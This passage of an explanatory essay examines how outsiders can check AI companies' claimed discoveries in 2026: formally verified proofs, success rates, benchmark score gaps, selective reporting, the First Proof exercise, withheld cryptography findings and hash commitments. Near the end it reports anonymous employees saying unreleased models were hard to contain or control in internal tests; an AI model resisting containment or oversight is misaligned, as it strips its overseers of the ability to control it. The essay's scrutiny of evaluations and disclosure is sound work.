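and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it, as the conjecture predicts. To disprove the conjecture, it is enough to give a map with a constant non-zero determinant and two different points that it sends to the same place, since no map can then recover both. An algebra program can confirm this from the formulas and the two points. In July 2026, people found a counterexample with a model that the public could already use. The public could therefore also give the model the same problem, but nobody needed to do that to confirm the counterexample.

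Some counterexamples are much harder to check. Borsuk's conjecture states that any bounded shape in n dimensions can be divided into n + 1 pieces that are each smaller across than the whole. The October release includes a paper on the conjecture's failure in dimension nine, where a counterexample requires both a shape and a proof that it can't be divided into ten such pieces. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in that release, but readers can't tell from the label "counterexample" alone how easy each one is to check.

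Informal proofs have to be checked by expert readers, who may be very few. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had found problems in it using AI models and written to Vakil. AI can make informal proofs easier to check too, but a proof may still contain errors when a model finds none, whereas a kernel accepts a proof only after confirming every step.

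Laboratory findings are the hardest of the four to check. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in molecular biology. Readers can examine the reasoning and statistics behind such a finding, but they need an experiment to learn whether the molecules behave as described. A second laboratory can run that experiment without the model, but it needs the protocol, the materials and the original data, which the teams in the cancer replication project often could not get even from university scientists. If a company withholds these as well as the model, outsiders can check very little.

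Unlike a proof, a laboratory finding is hard to judge without knowing how many other attempts failed. If a model proposes 200 false hypotheses and scientists test each one at the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will appear to succeed by chance.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish. Mathematicians currently have much better evidence that the hypothesis is true than explanations of why it is true.

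Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects that trusting a Lean check is "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified, but does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them personally. By this standard, mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they use, since hardly anyone reads the proof of every result they cite. Lean's authority is also unusually easy to question, because anyone can read the kernel's code, write a rival checker or run the proof again, which is far more than outsiders can do with an unreleased model.

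A more serious complaint is that mathematicians want proofs for the ideas in them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argued that people could do many other things, some of them practical, if they understood the new ideas in all 372 October results. A theorem that nobody understands is still useful because other proofs can cite it, but its readers may not learn a technique they could apply to the next problem. After the Riemann announcement, Aaronson expected the Lean proof to stand but thought it would take years to extract the ideas.

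Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because no one could check all the cases by hand. But people understood the overall strategy, and the computer only did the repetitive part. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians have to work out much of the strategy from the code.

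They do have some help from Alpöge's own account of the discovery. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he describes starting from a simpler mathematical setting and looking for one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Long formal proofs can also be made much shorter. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of about 500,000 lines on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which Hales reports was later pruned to about 200,000.

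## What success rates and test scores show when the model is unreleased

The Lean check of the Riemann hypothesis would have had the same result however many attempts Claude needed and however many of the ideas Alpöge supplied. To judge how capable a model is or how much people helped it, readers also need to know how often it failed and what it was given to work with.

### Counting the failures

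Suppose two companies each announce that a model has solved ten open problems. Company A tried 12 problems and Company B tried 1,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 10 | 10 |
| Problems tried | 12 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 83% | 1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 55% to 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

A mathematician with a similar problem would have good reason to try Company A's model. With Company B's model, she could expect to solve about one problem in a hundred. But if the companies publish only the ten proofs, she can't tell which model succeeds more often.

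A company can also run its model many times on the same problem. If the model has a 1% chance of solving it in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 runs, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. If at least one of 100 runs succeeded, the company could truthfully announce that its model had solved the problem, though a customer who tried once would have a 99% chance of failing.

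A model's score on a published test can depend on how many runs are counted. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a mostly private set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the 48 hardest problems. The model solved six in each run, but not the same six, so it solved eight at least once. Its score was 13% for each run alone and 17% for the two combined.

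More runs don't always help. If a model solved one problem in a hundred every time and never solved the others, its average success rate would be 1% per run, but running it 100 times on each problem would gain nothing. Somebody also has to recognise the run that worked. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs automatically, so a company can try thousands of times and keep whatever passes. But if a model suggested 100 treatments for a disease, someone would have to test them all.

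When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in August 2026, outsiders had only a rumour about how many problems it had tried. In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a claim from unnamed sources that the company had tried about 500. Outsiders could not confirm or refute this from the ten proofs. If it were true, the success rate would be about 2%. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the price of roughly $2,000 per result covered the tokens for successful solutions. If each of the rumoured failures cost as much as a success, the price per solved problem would be about $100,000.

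According to eWeek, Anthropic's Alpöge said that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Anyone with an account could try to repeat this. The task was easier than OpenAI's, though, because people already knew that a model could solve these ten problems.

### What OpenAI's October figures support

OpenAI disclosed much more about its October release. The 372 results from about 4,000 problems give a success rate of 9.3%. With so many problems, the uncertainty due to chance is only about plus or minus one percentage point. The rate depends far more on what counts as a success, as the figures from Leech and colleagues show.

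| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result on the problem | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's account | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The number in the last row could rise even if the model doesn't change, since OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs. Headlines about 722 papers are less useful for calculating a rate because many problems have more than one paper. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI progress, also warns that these are counts of manuscripts, not of breakthroughs that independent experts have certified.

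These percentages mean little unless we know how OpenAI chose the problems. A company could raise its success rate by picking problems that look easy, or lower it by including famous ones that nobody expects to solve. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The later, lower rate may be due to harder problems rather than a worse model.

They also count 90 results on the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. Important problems may not always be the hardest, or OpenAI may have put more effort into them. A list of all 4,000 problems, with the outcome and computing time for each, would help explain the difference.

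Such a list would also show how OpenAI treated partial solutions. The 372 results include special cases, such as a proof that works only for certain shapes or numbers. If the model proved a minor lemma but couldn't solve the problem it was working on, someone had to decide whether to count that as a result or a failure.

The model's usefulness to a mathematician also depends on how it failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. It might have reported that it was stuck or written a confident but wrong proof, and the success rate would be 9.3% either way. In the second case, about nine in ten of its proofs would be wrong, and the mathematician would have to find the correct ones.

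According to OpenAI, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long on average, the total would be about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. That would still be very cheap for research mathematics, but it is nearly 11 times the three hours OpenAI advertised.

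OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent is good news for anyone who hopes to use the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American contrasting this with the Navier–Stokes solution, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. Those agents ran for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. The solution showed what OpenAI could do with its model and a huge budget, but very little about what one agent could do in an afternoon. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) similarly calls the October release a broader test of the model.

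A company that uses a single prompt can still run it many times. Constantin reported that two of the most impressive results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues inferred from this that the zeta result needed far more than three hours. The low cost of the average result therefore doesn't show that these two were also inexpensive.

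The AI researcher Gary Marcus was harsher in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), complaining that outsiders knew nothing about the architecture, the training, the procedure or the failure rate. He was wrong about the failure rate, given the figure of 4,000 problems, but he asked a good question about the procedure. The model might have written each proof in a single attempt or revised it repeatedly until Lean accepted it, and the proofs would look the same either way. If it relied on Lean to guide its revisions, its success might not carry over to fields that have no automatic checker.

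### How much of the work was the model's

In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), Mossel argues that claims of scientific discovery by language models do not yet meet a basic standard of science. This standard, from the philosopher Karl Popper, requires a scientific claim to be one that evidence could show to be false.

Mossel gives several reasons why evidence can't do so here. Companies keep their training data secret, so nobody can check whether the finding was already in it. They update their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment. They rarely publish the whole conversation, which would show how many of the ideas came from the scientists. They also tend to leave out failed attempts, and they don't show what the same researchers could have done with the same resources but no AI.

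The concern about training data applies even to problems listed as open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that listed them, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that solved the problems.

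Mossel gives other examples of claims that looked weaker after closer examination. In 2022, DeepMind announced that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new ways to multiply matrices, but other researchers then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In 2023, DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million crystal structures, and experts replied that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. In the third example, language models did much worse on school mathematics problems after researchers changed the names and numbers.

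The AlphaTensor case is mostly about whether AI was necessary, since an algorithm can be new even if a simpler method could also have found it. The GNoME case is about whether the discoveries were any good. Neither system was a language model. Mossel treats the school problems as strong evidence that language models retrieve answers instead of reasoning, but that explanation doesn't fit the models of late 2026, which have proved theorems nobody had proved before.

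AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, is a closer match for the recent announcements. A team that included Terence Tao tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Mossel praises the team for choosing the problems in advance and limiting the time, but the team did not report the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing power. Mossel adds that several researchers worked at the same time, so one person's insight could have reached another person's session without anyone noticing.

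To fix this, Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to publish four things: the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the architecture and weights, and a complete log of the prompts and answers. The first three would require a fully open model, which rules out every leading American company. A company could easily publish the log, which would answer most questions about human help. The list omits the number of failed attempts, even though Mossel had complained about its absence.

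The proposal also calls for more than is needed to test some claims. If OpenAI says that its model can make progress on about 9% of a certain kind of problem, anyone with access to the model could test this by giving it a few hundred new problems of that kind. They wouldn't need the weights or the training data. The training data matter for testing a different claim, that the ideas in a proof originated with the model.

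Experts can partly test that claim by comparing a proof with the published literature. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) did this for 38 of the 372 groups of results in the October release, listing which techniques seemed new and which had precedents. Xie calls the judgements of novelty provisional. This method can only find published precedents, so it doesn't help when the disputed source is a private draft.

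### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI is about the private drafts that he and Alpöge put into the coding tool Codex. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that this work influenced OpenAI's direction. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster also believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the project.

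OpenAI denies any ties to their work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the previous two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science.

The two sides are arguing about several possible routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| How the work could have influenced the solution | Records that could test this |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff heard about the method and steered the model towards it | Dated messages, project notes and every prompt |
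| The model trained on the Codex sessions | The date when training data collection ended, and a search of the data for passages from the drafts |
| The model looked up the sessions while it was working | A log of every file and tool the agents used |

OpenAI holds all of these records. Buckmaster and Alpöge can use their own drafts to show what they had written and when, which any comparison would need. But their drafts can't show what happened inside OpenAI.

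The training question may be the easiest to answer. If OpenAI stopped collecting the model's training data before the first relevant Codex session, the model can't have learned the method from those sessions. Even if OpenAI stopped later, similar proofs would be weak evidence that the model learned from them, because both teams could read the same published papers.

The prompts would reveal more about human influence. If OpenAI's staff gave the agents only the official problem, it would be hard to argue that they had steered the model. If the prompts suggested a particular method, somebody at OpenAI supplied part of the idea, and the next question would be where that person got it. The 10,000 agents may have received a great many prompts, including ones they wrote to one another, but people probably wrote only a small share.

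OpenAI could also give the same prompts to a version of the model from before the drafts existed. A success would show that the model didn't need the drafts, though a failure would prove little.

Without these records, the public evidence supports neither side strongly. Buckmaster's sessions with Codex show that OpenAI's systems received the drafts, but not that anyone read them or trained a model on them.

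### When the released model scores lower

Companies announce test scores for unreleased models too, and outsiders get a chance to check them when the model is released. The best-known discrepancy concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when other models had solved less than 2%. The public version came out on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested it that month, it scored about 10%.

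Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's tests. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. It may also have given the model more computing power for each problem, or used a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the test had 180 and Epoch AI's later one had 290.

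The different problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, while 10% on 290 means 29. If the larger set included all of the smaller one, the released model solved at most 29 of the original 180, or 16%.

The model had also changed. OpenAI's staff said they had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested the December version on visual puzzles, confirmed that the public version was a different model. The 25% may therefore have been an accurate score for a model that customers never got, run with more computing power than most of them would have paid for.

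Even so, scores can differ widely when a model is released soon after it is announced. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares scores for o3-mini, a smaller model that came out in January 2025. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. If both tested the same model, differences in the set-up and the choice of problems were enough to roughly triple the score. A company that publishes a score without describing the scaffold and the computing budget leaves out much of what produced it.

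Some people suspected a worse explanation, that OpenAI had trained on the answers. The company had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though most people learned this only around the time it announced o3. Later results give some reason to doubt the suspicion. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, among the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld (50%). Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern, unless the withheld problems happened to be much easier. But GPT-5.2 Pro is a later model, so its results don't settle whether OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

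In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the test's problems, so old scores are not directly comparable with new ones. Models have also improved so much that o3's score is now mainly of historical interest.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A company can also get a misleadingly high score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The study found that a few large companies had been able to test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

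Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, and chance typically moved each score by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores would on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Readers who saw only that score would think the model had improved. In practice some versions would really be better than others, so choosing the top scorer is a sensible way to develop a product. But its first score is partly luck, so the company should then test it again on fresh votes.

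The site's operators replied that they had announced their policy on private testing and that any company could submit models. Their reply addresses the charge of secret favouritism better than the statistical problem, which would remain even if every company tested 27 versions.

Meta also advertised a second-place ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked around thirtieth when the ranking site tested it. Outsiders could discover this within days because the weights were public, whereas with an unreleased model they would have had only the advertised ranking.

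Companies also choose which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, lists 231 benchmarks, or standard tests, that the developers highlighted. Of these, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and about 39% appeared for only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

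Someone who wants to compare two models therefore often can't find a test that both companies reported. Companies describe the same test differently, too. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and some of the others used it as evidence of reasoning. The developers had also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

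Baack and colleagues argue that companies now use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to measure it. Their dataset covers only the tests that companies highlighted, so it doesn't show how often companies hide bad results. It also leaves out technical reports, which often contain many more scores than the announcements. A company may be the only one to use a test because its model has an unusual purpose.

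Selective reporting alone can make a model look better than it is. If two companies' models are equally good and chance decides which one wins each of 20 tests, each company will have about ten wins to announce. If each announces only its wins, both lists could be accurate, but readers who saw only one would think that company's model was better.

### First Proof fixes the problems in advance

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians tried to remove this kind of choice with an exercise called First Proof. They published ten research questions that they had already answered, but kept the answers secret until a deadline. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants had a week to answer them with their AI models.

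This design answers several of the questions that OpenAI's October figures leave open. The organisers chose the problems, so a company couldn't pick ones that suited its model. Everyone knew there were ten, so an entrant that solved five couldn't present them as five out of five. The answers were also very unlikely to be in the models' training data, because nobody had published them.

Together, the models solved more than half of the problems, according to Quanta Magazine. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI entered an unreleased model and, after feedback from experts, came to believe that at least five of its ten proofs were correct. Google DeepMind said its system had solved six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Public models answered all ten problems, but only two of the answers were correct.

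That contrast is useful evidence that the companies' internal systems were ahead of the ones they sold at the time, but it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the models themselves. OpenAI's experts worked alongside its model, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the first attempt as a "chaotic sprint" that included human prompting, which was against the rules. The pilot fixed the number of problems, but outsiders couldn't see how many times a company ran its model on each one or how much computing power it used.

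Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate. A model that solves five out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The organisers would need about 400 problems to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, and each problem requires a mathematician to solve a research question and keep the answer secret.

OpenAI later updated its report to say it could now handle such problems with a simple prompting strategy. This would remove most of the doubt about human help, but the answers were public by then, so a new test needed new problems. In its account of the first attempt, OpenAI had already said it hoped to discuss "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework" with the organisers.

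The organisers set stricter rules for a second round, which also covered a broader range of mathematics. The results were again mixed, and Scientific American concluded that language models were becoming useful research assistants but still had deep flaws. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the new rules. The other AI companies have no score from that round, and their absence doesn't show whether they expected to do badly.

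## Withholding dangerous methods and proving a result without revealing it

The organisers of First Proof hid their answers for about a week to keep the test fair. AI companies now keep some results secret because criminals or hostile governments could use them. In those cases outsiders have neither the model nor the result to check.

### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and shows who sent them. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed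 to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

The companies did not name the algorithms or describe the attacks. They said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they gave no date for publishing them later. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years sooner than planned. Their plan to do so much work early is some evidence that they believe what they announced.

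The public had first heard of the discoveries on 2 December from the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they had made this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so it was not fully independent. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The two messages are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and operators have to start long before anyone can attack them, but *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government.

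Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added its own confirmation the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

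This is useful evidence that the result is correct, because the NCSC did not make the discovery and employs people who can judge it. But the agency learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report how anyone established that it was valid. If British mathematicians relied on the NSA's judgement instead of working through the attack themselves, only one government has checked it. Whitehouse also did not say how much of the work a model had done, and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

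Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the discoveries break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Without that information, people online guessed that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that by Saturday a US official felt the need to say that "people don't need to hoard food".

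### Two attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery very differently. On 28 July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

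The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each additional bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Outsiders could check this result without Claude. The attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key and forges a signature. Anthropic's post also described a faster attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. That attack is still far too slow to run, so experts have to check the argument that it would work.

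Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet, so publishing the attack put no one at risk. Publication also stopped a weak design from becoming a standard. The December weaknesses, however, are in cryptography that people already use.

Anthropic took a middle course with its work on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. On 16 November it privately sent its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, most of them at universities. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the results and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment explained that the new attack was important in theory, but that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer (the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

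Even this caused some alarm. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) recalls that people found the group's new website before it had published anything, saw the names of leading cryptographers and a promise of a statement, and assumed the worst. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But once the group published its assessment, other cryptographers could read both the attack and the reasons not to worry about it.

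### Earlier disputes over dangerous results

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 about H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to Science and Nature.

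In December 2011, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The plan was to give the full papers only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping the papers from spreading further. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

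The advisory board reversed its advice at the end of March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more about the risks and benefits. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing the main conclusions and methods of Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full by the end of June. Flu researchers had paused this kind of experiment, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year. The episode delayed publication by some months but did not produce a lasting way to share a dangerous result with a limited group.

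Computer security has come closer to a settled practice. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe two early positions. Some people opposed publishing flaws at all because attackers would use them as instructions. Others wanted everything published at once, so that users could protect themselves and software makers would be under pressure to act. Most of the field now follows a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix.

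Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes anyway. Without the deadline, a company could ignore the flaw for as long as it stayed secret.

People can work out withheld details from hints. In 2008, the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. He secretly persuaded the main software makers to release fixes together on 8 July, and asked other experts not to speculate about the flaw until August. One of them guessed it publicly 13 days after the fixes were released.

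Coordinated disclosure works less well for the mathematics of cryptography. A weak algorithm may be built into thousands of products from many companies, some of which no longer exist. There is often no patch, and users have to replace the algorithm. The NCSC's timetable, which it did not change in December, gives organisations until the end of 2030 to do this for their highest-priority systems. A 90-day deadline would therefore expose many users, but with no deadline, outsiders may never get to check the result.

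### The argument for withholding a method

The safety argument for secrecy depends on four premises:

1. Attackers could use the method if they had it.
2. They will not soon find it by themselves.
3. Defenders can use the extra time to protect people.
4. This protection is worth more than what everyone else loses by not seeing the result.

Outsiders cannot test whether attackers could use the method, because they do not know what it does. Anthropic published its lattice attack, which was useless in practice, and withheld the December one, so readers might infer that the December attack is closer to practical use. Whitehouse's comment that the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark" suggests the same. Neither is strong evidence, and a method that is impractical today may become practical when someone improves it.

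There is more reason to doubt that attackers will be slow to find the method. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third developer could do so too. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few AI laboratories. Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

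Keeping a method secret has delayed its spread before. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised the system now called RSA, which the agency kept secret. Three academics in the United States found it independently and published it four years later. They were working without AI, which could make such a delay shorter today. In April, Anthropic wrote of its models' hacking abilities that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", in a passage Willison quoted.

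The companies' two arguments in December are also in tension. To oppose limits on their research, they quoted Goldwasser's point that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. But the sooner adversaries do so, the less the companies gain by keeping their own findings secret. Both arguments can be right only if secrecy delays adversaries for a short time and that delay is useful.

How useful it is depends on how long defenders need. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for this. Let s be the number of years that information has to stay secret, m the number of years needed to replace the cryptography, and a the number of years until attackers can break it. Some information will be exposed if

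s + m > a.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 3 years and attackers will have a method in 5. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 13. An attacker who saves an encrypted copy can read it from year 5, so it will be exposed for 8 years. If keeping the method secret delays the attackers by 2 years, the exposure falls to 6 years. If the hospital also finishes its switch a year sooner, the exposure falls to 5 years.

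The best argument for secrecy in this case is that defenders can act without knowing the details. A hospital can follow the advice to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever of the older algorithms is weak. With most software flaws, users need to know which program to update. But an organisation with hundreds of systems would still like to know which ones to replace first, and the companies' statement doesn't help with that.

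The main problem with secrecy is that the public has to trust the companies that benefit from it. They get credit for a striking discovery without letting other scientists examine it, and they keep a method that rivals would like to have. These benefits do not show that their safety concerns are insincere, but a company with no such concerns would also benefit from secrecy. One way to tell the difference is to ask the companies for information that would not help an attacker, such as whether outside experts have reproduced the attack.

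Even a list of failed attacks can be sensitive. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a list would make a success rate meaningful in mathematics, but in December a list of every algorithm that resisted would have let readers work out which ones had been broken.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

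These sources were anonymous and the report contains no test results, so readers cannot judge how dangerous the models are. The report does count against the theory that talk of danger is only marketing, because the employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety and release too much. A company that withholds a model also gives up revenue from selling access, whereas withholding a method costs it much less. But the company can still profit from using the model itself, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," so the risks of that use remain.

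### Committing to a secret text

Scientists found a partial solution to this problem in the seventeenth century. In 1610, Galileo looked at Saturn through a telescope too weak to show its rings clearly, and thought he saw a planet made of three parts. He wanted credit for the discovery but also time to study it, so he sent other astronomers a jumble of 37 letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet to be triple".

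Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and found a different sentence, in rather poor Latin, about Mars having two moons. An anagram can therefore fail if readers solve it too early, or if the author later chooses whichever solution turns out to be true.

A modern commitment is designed to prevent both. The author takes the secret text, adds a random value and puts them through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a short code:

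c = H(text, random value).

The author calculates c from a text and a random value, then publishes c. Later, the author reveals the text and the random value, and anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether it gives c.

Here is an example with a toy hash function. It joins the text and the random value into one number, squares it and keeps the last six digits. Suppose a company has found a flaw in algorithm number 7 on a public list, and draws the random value 4831. The calculation is

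74831² = 5,599,678,561,

so the company publishes 678561. A year later it reveals 7 and 4831, and readers do the sum and get the same six digits.

The toy function has the same fault as Galileo's anagram. The square of 574831 is 330,430,678,561, which ends in the same six digits, so the company could have claimed it had meant algorithm 57 all along. Real hash functions such as SHA-3 produce much longer codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same code.

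The random value stops people from guessing. If the list has 20 algorithms and the company hashes only the name of the weak one, a reader can hash all 20 names and see which one matches. A 128-bit random value raises the number of possibilities to 20 × 2¹²⁸, and a computer that tried a trillion of them a second would need about 200 billion billion years to try them all.

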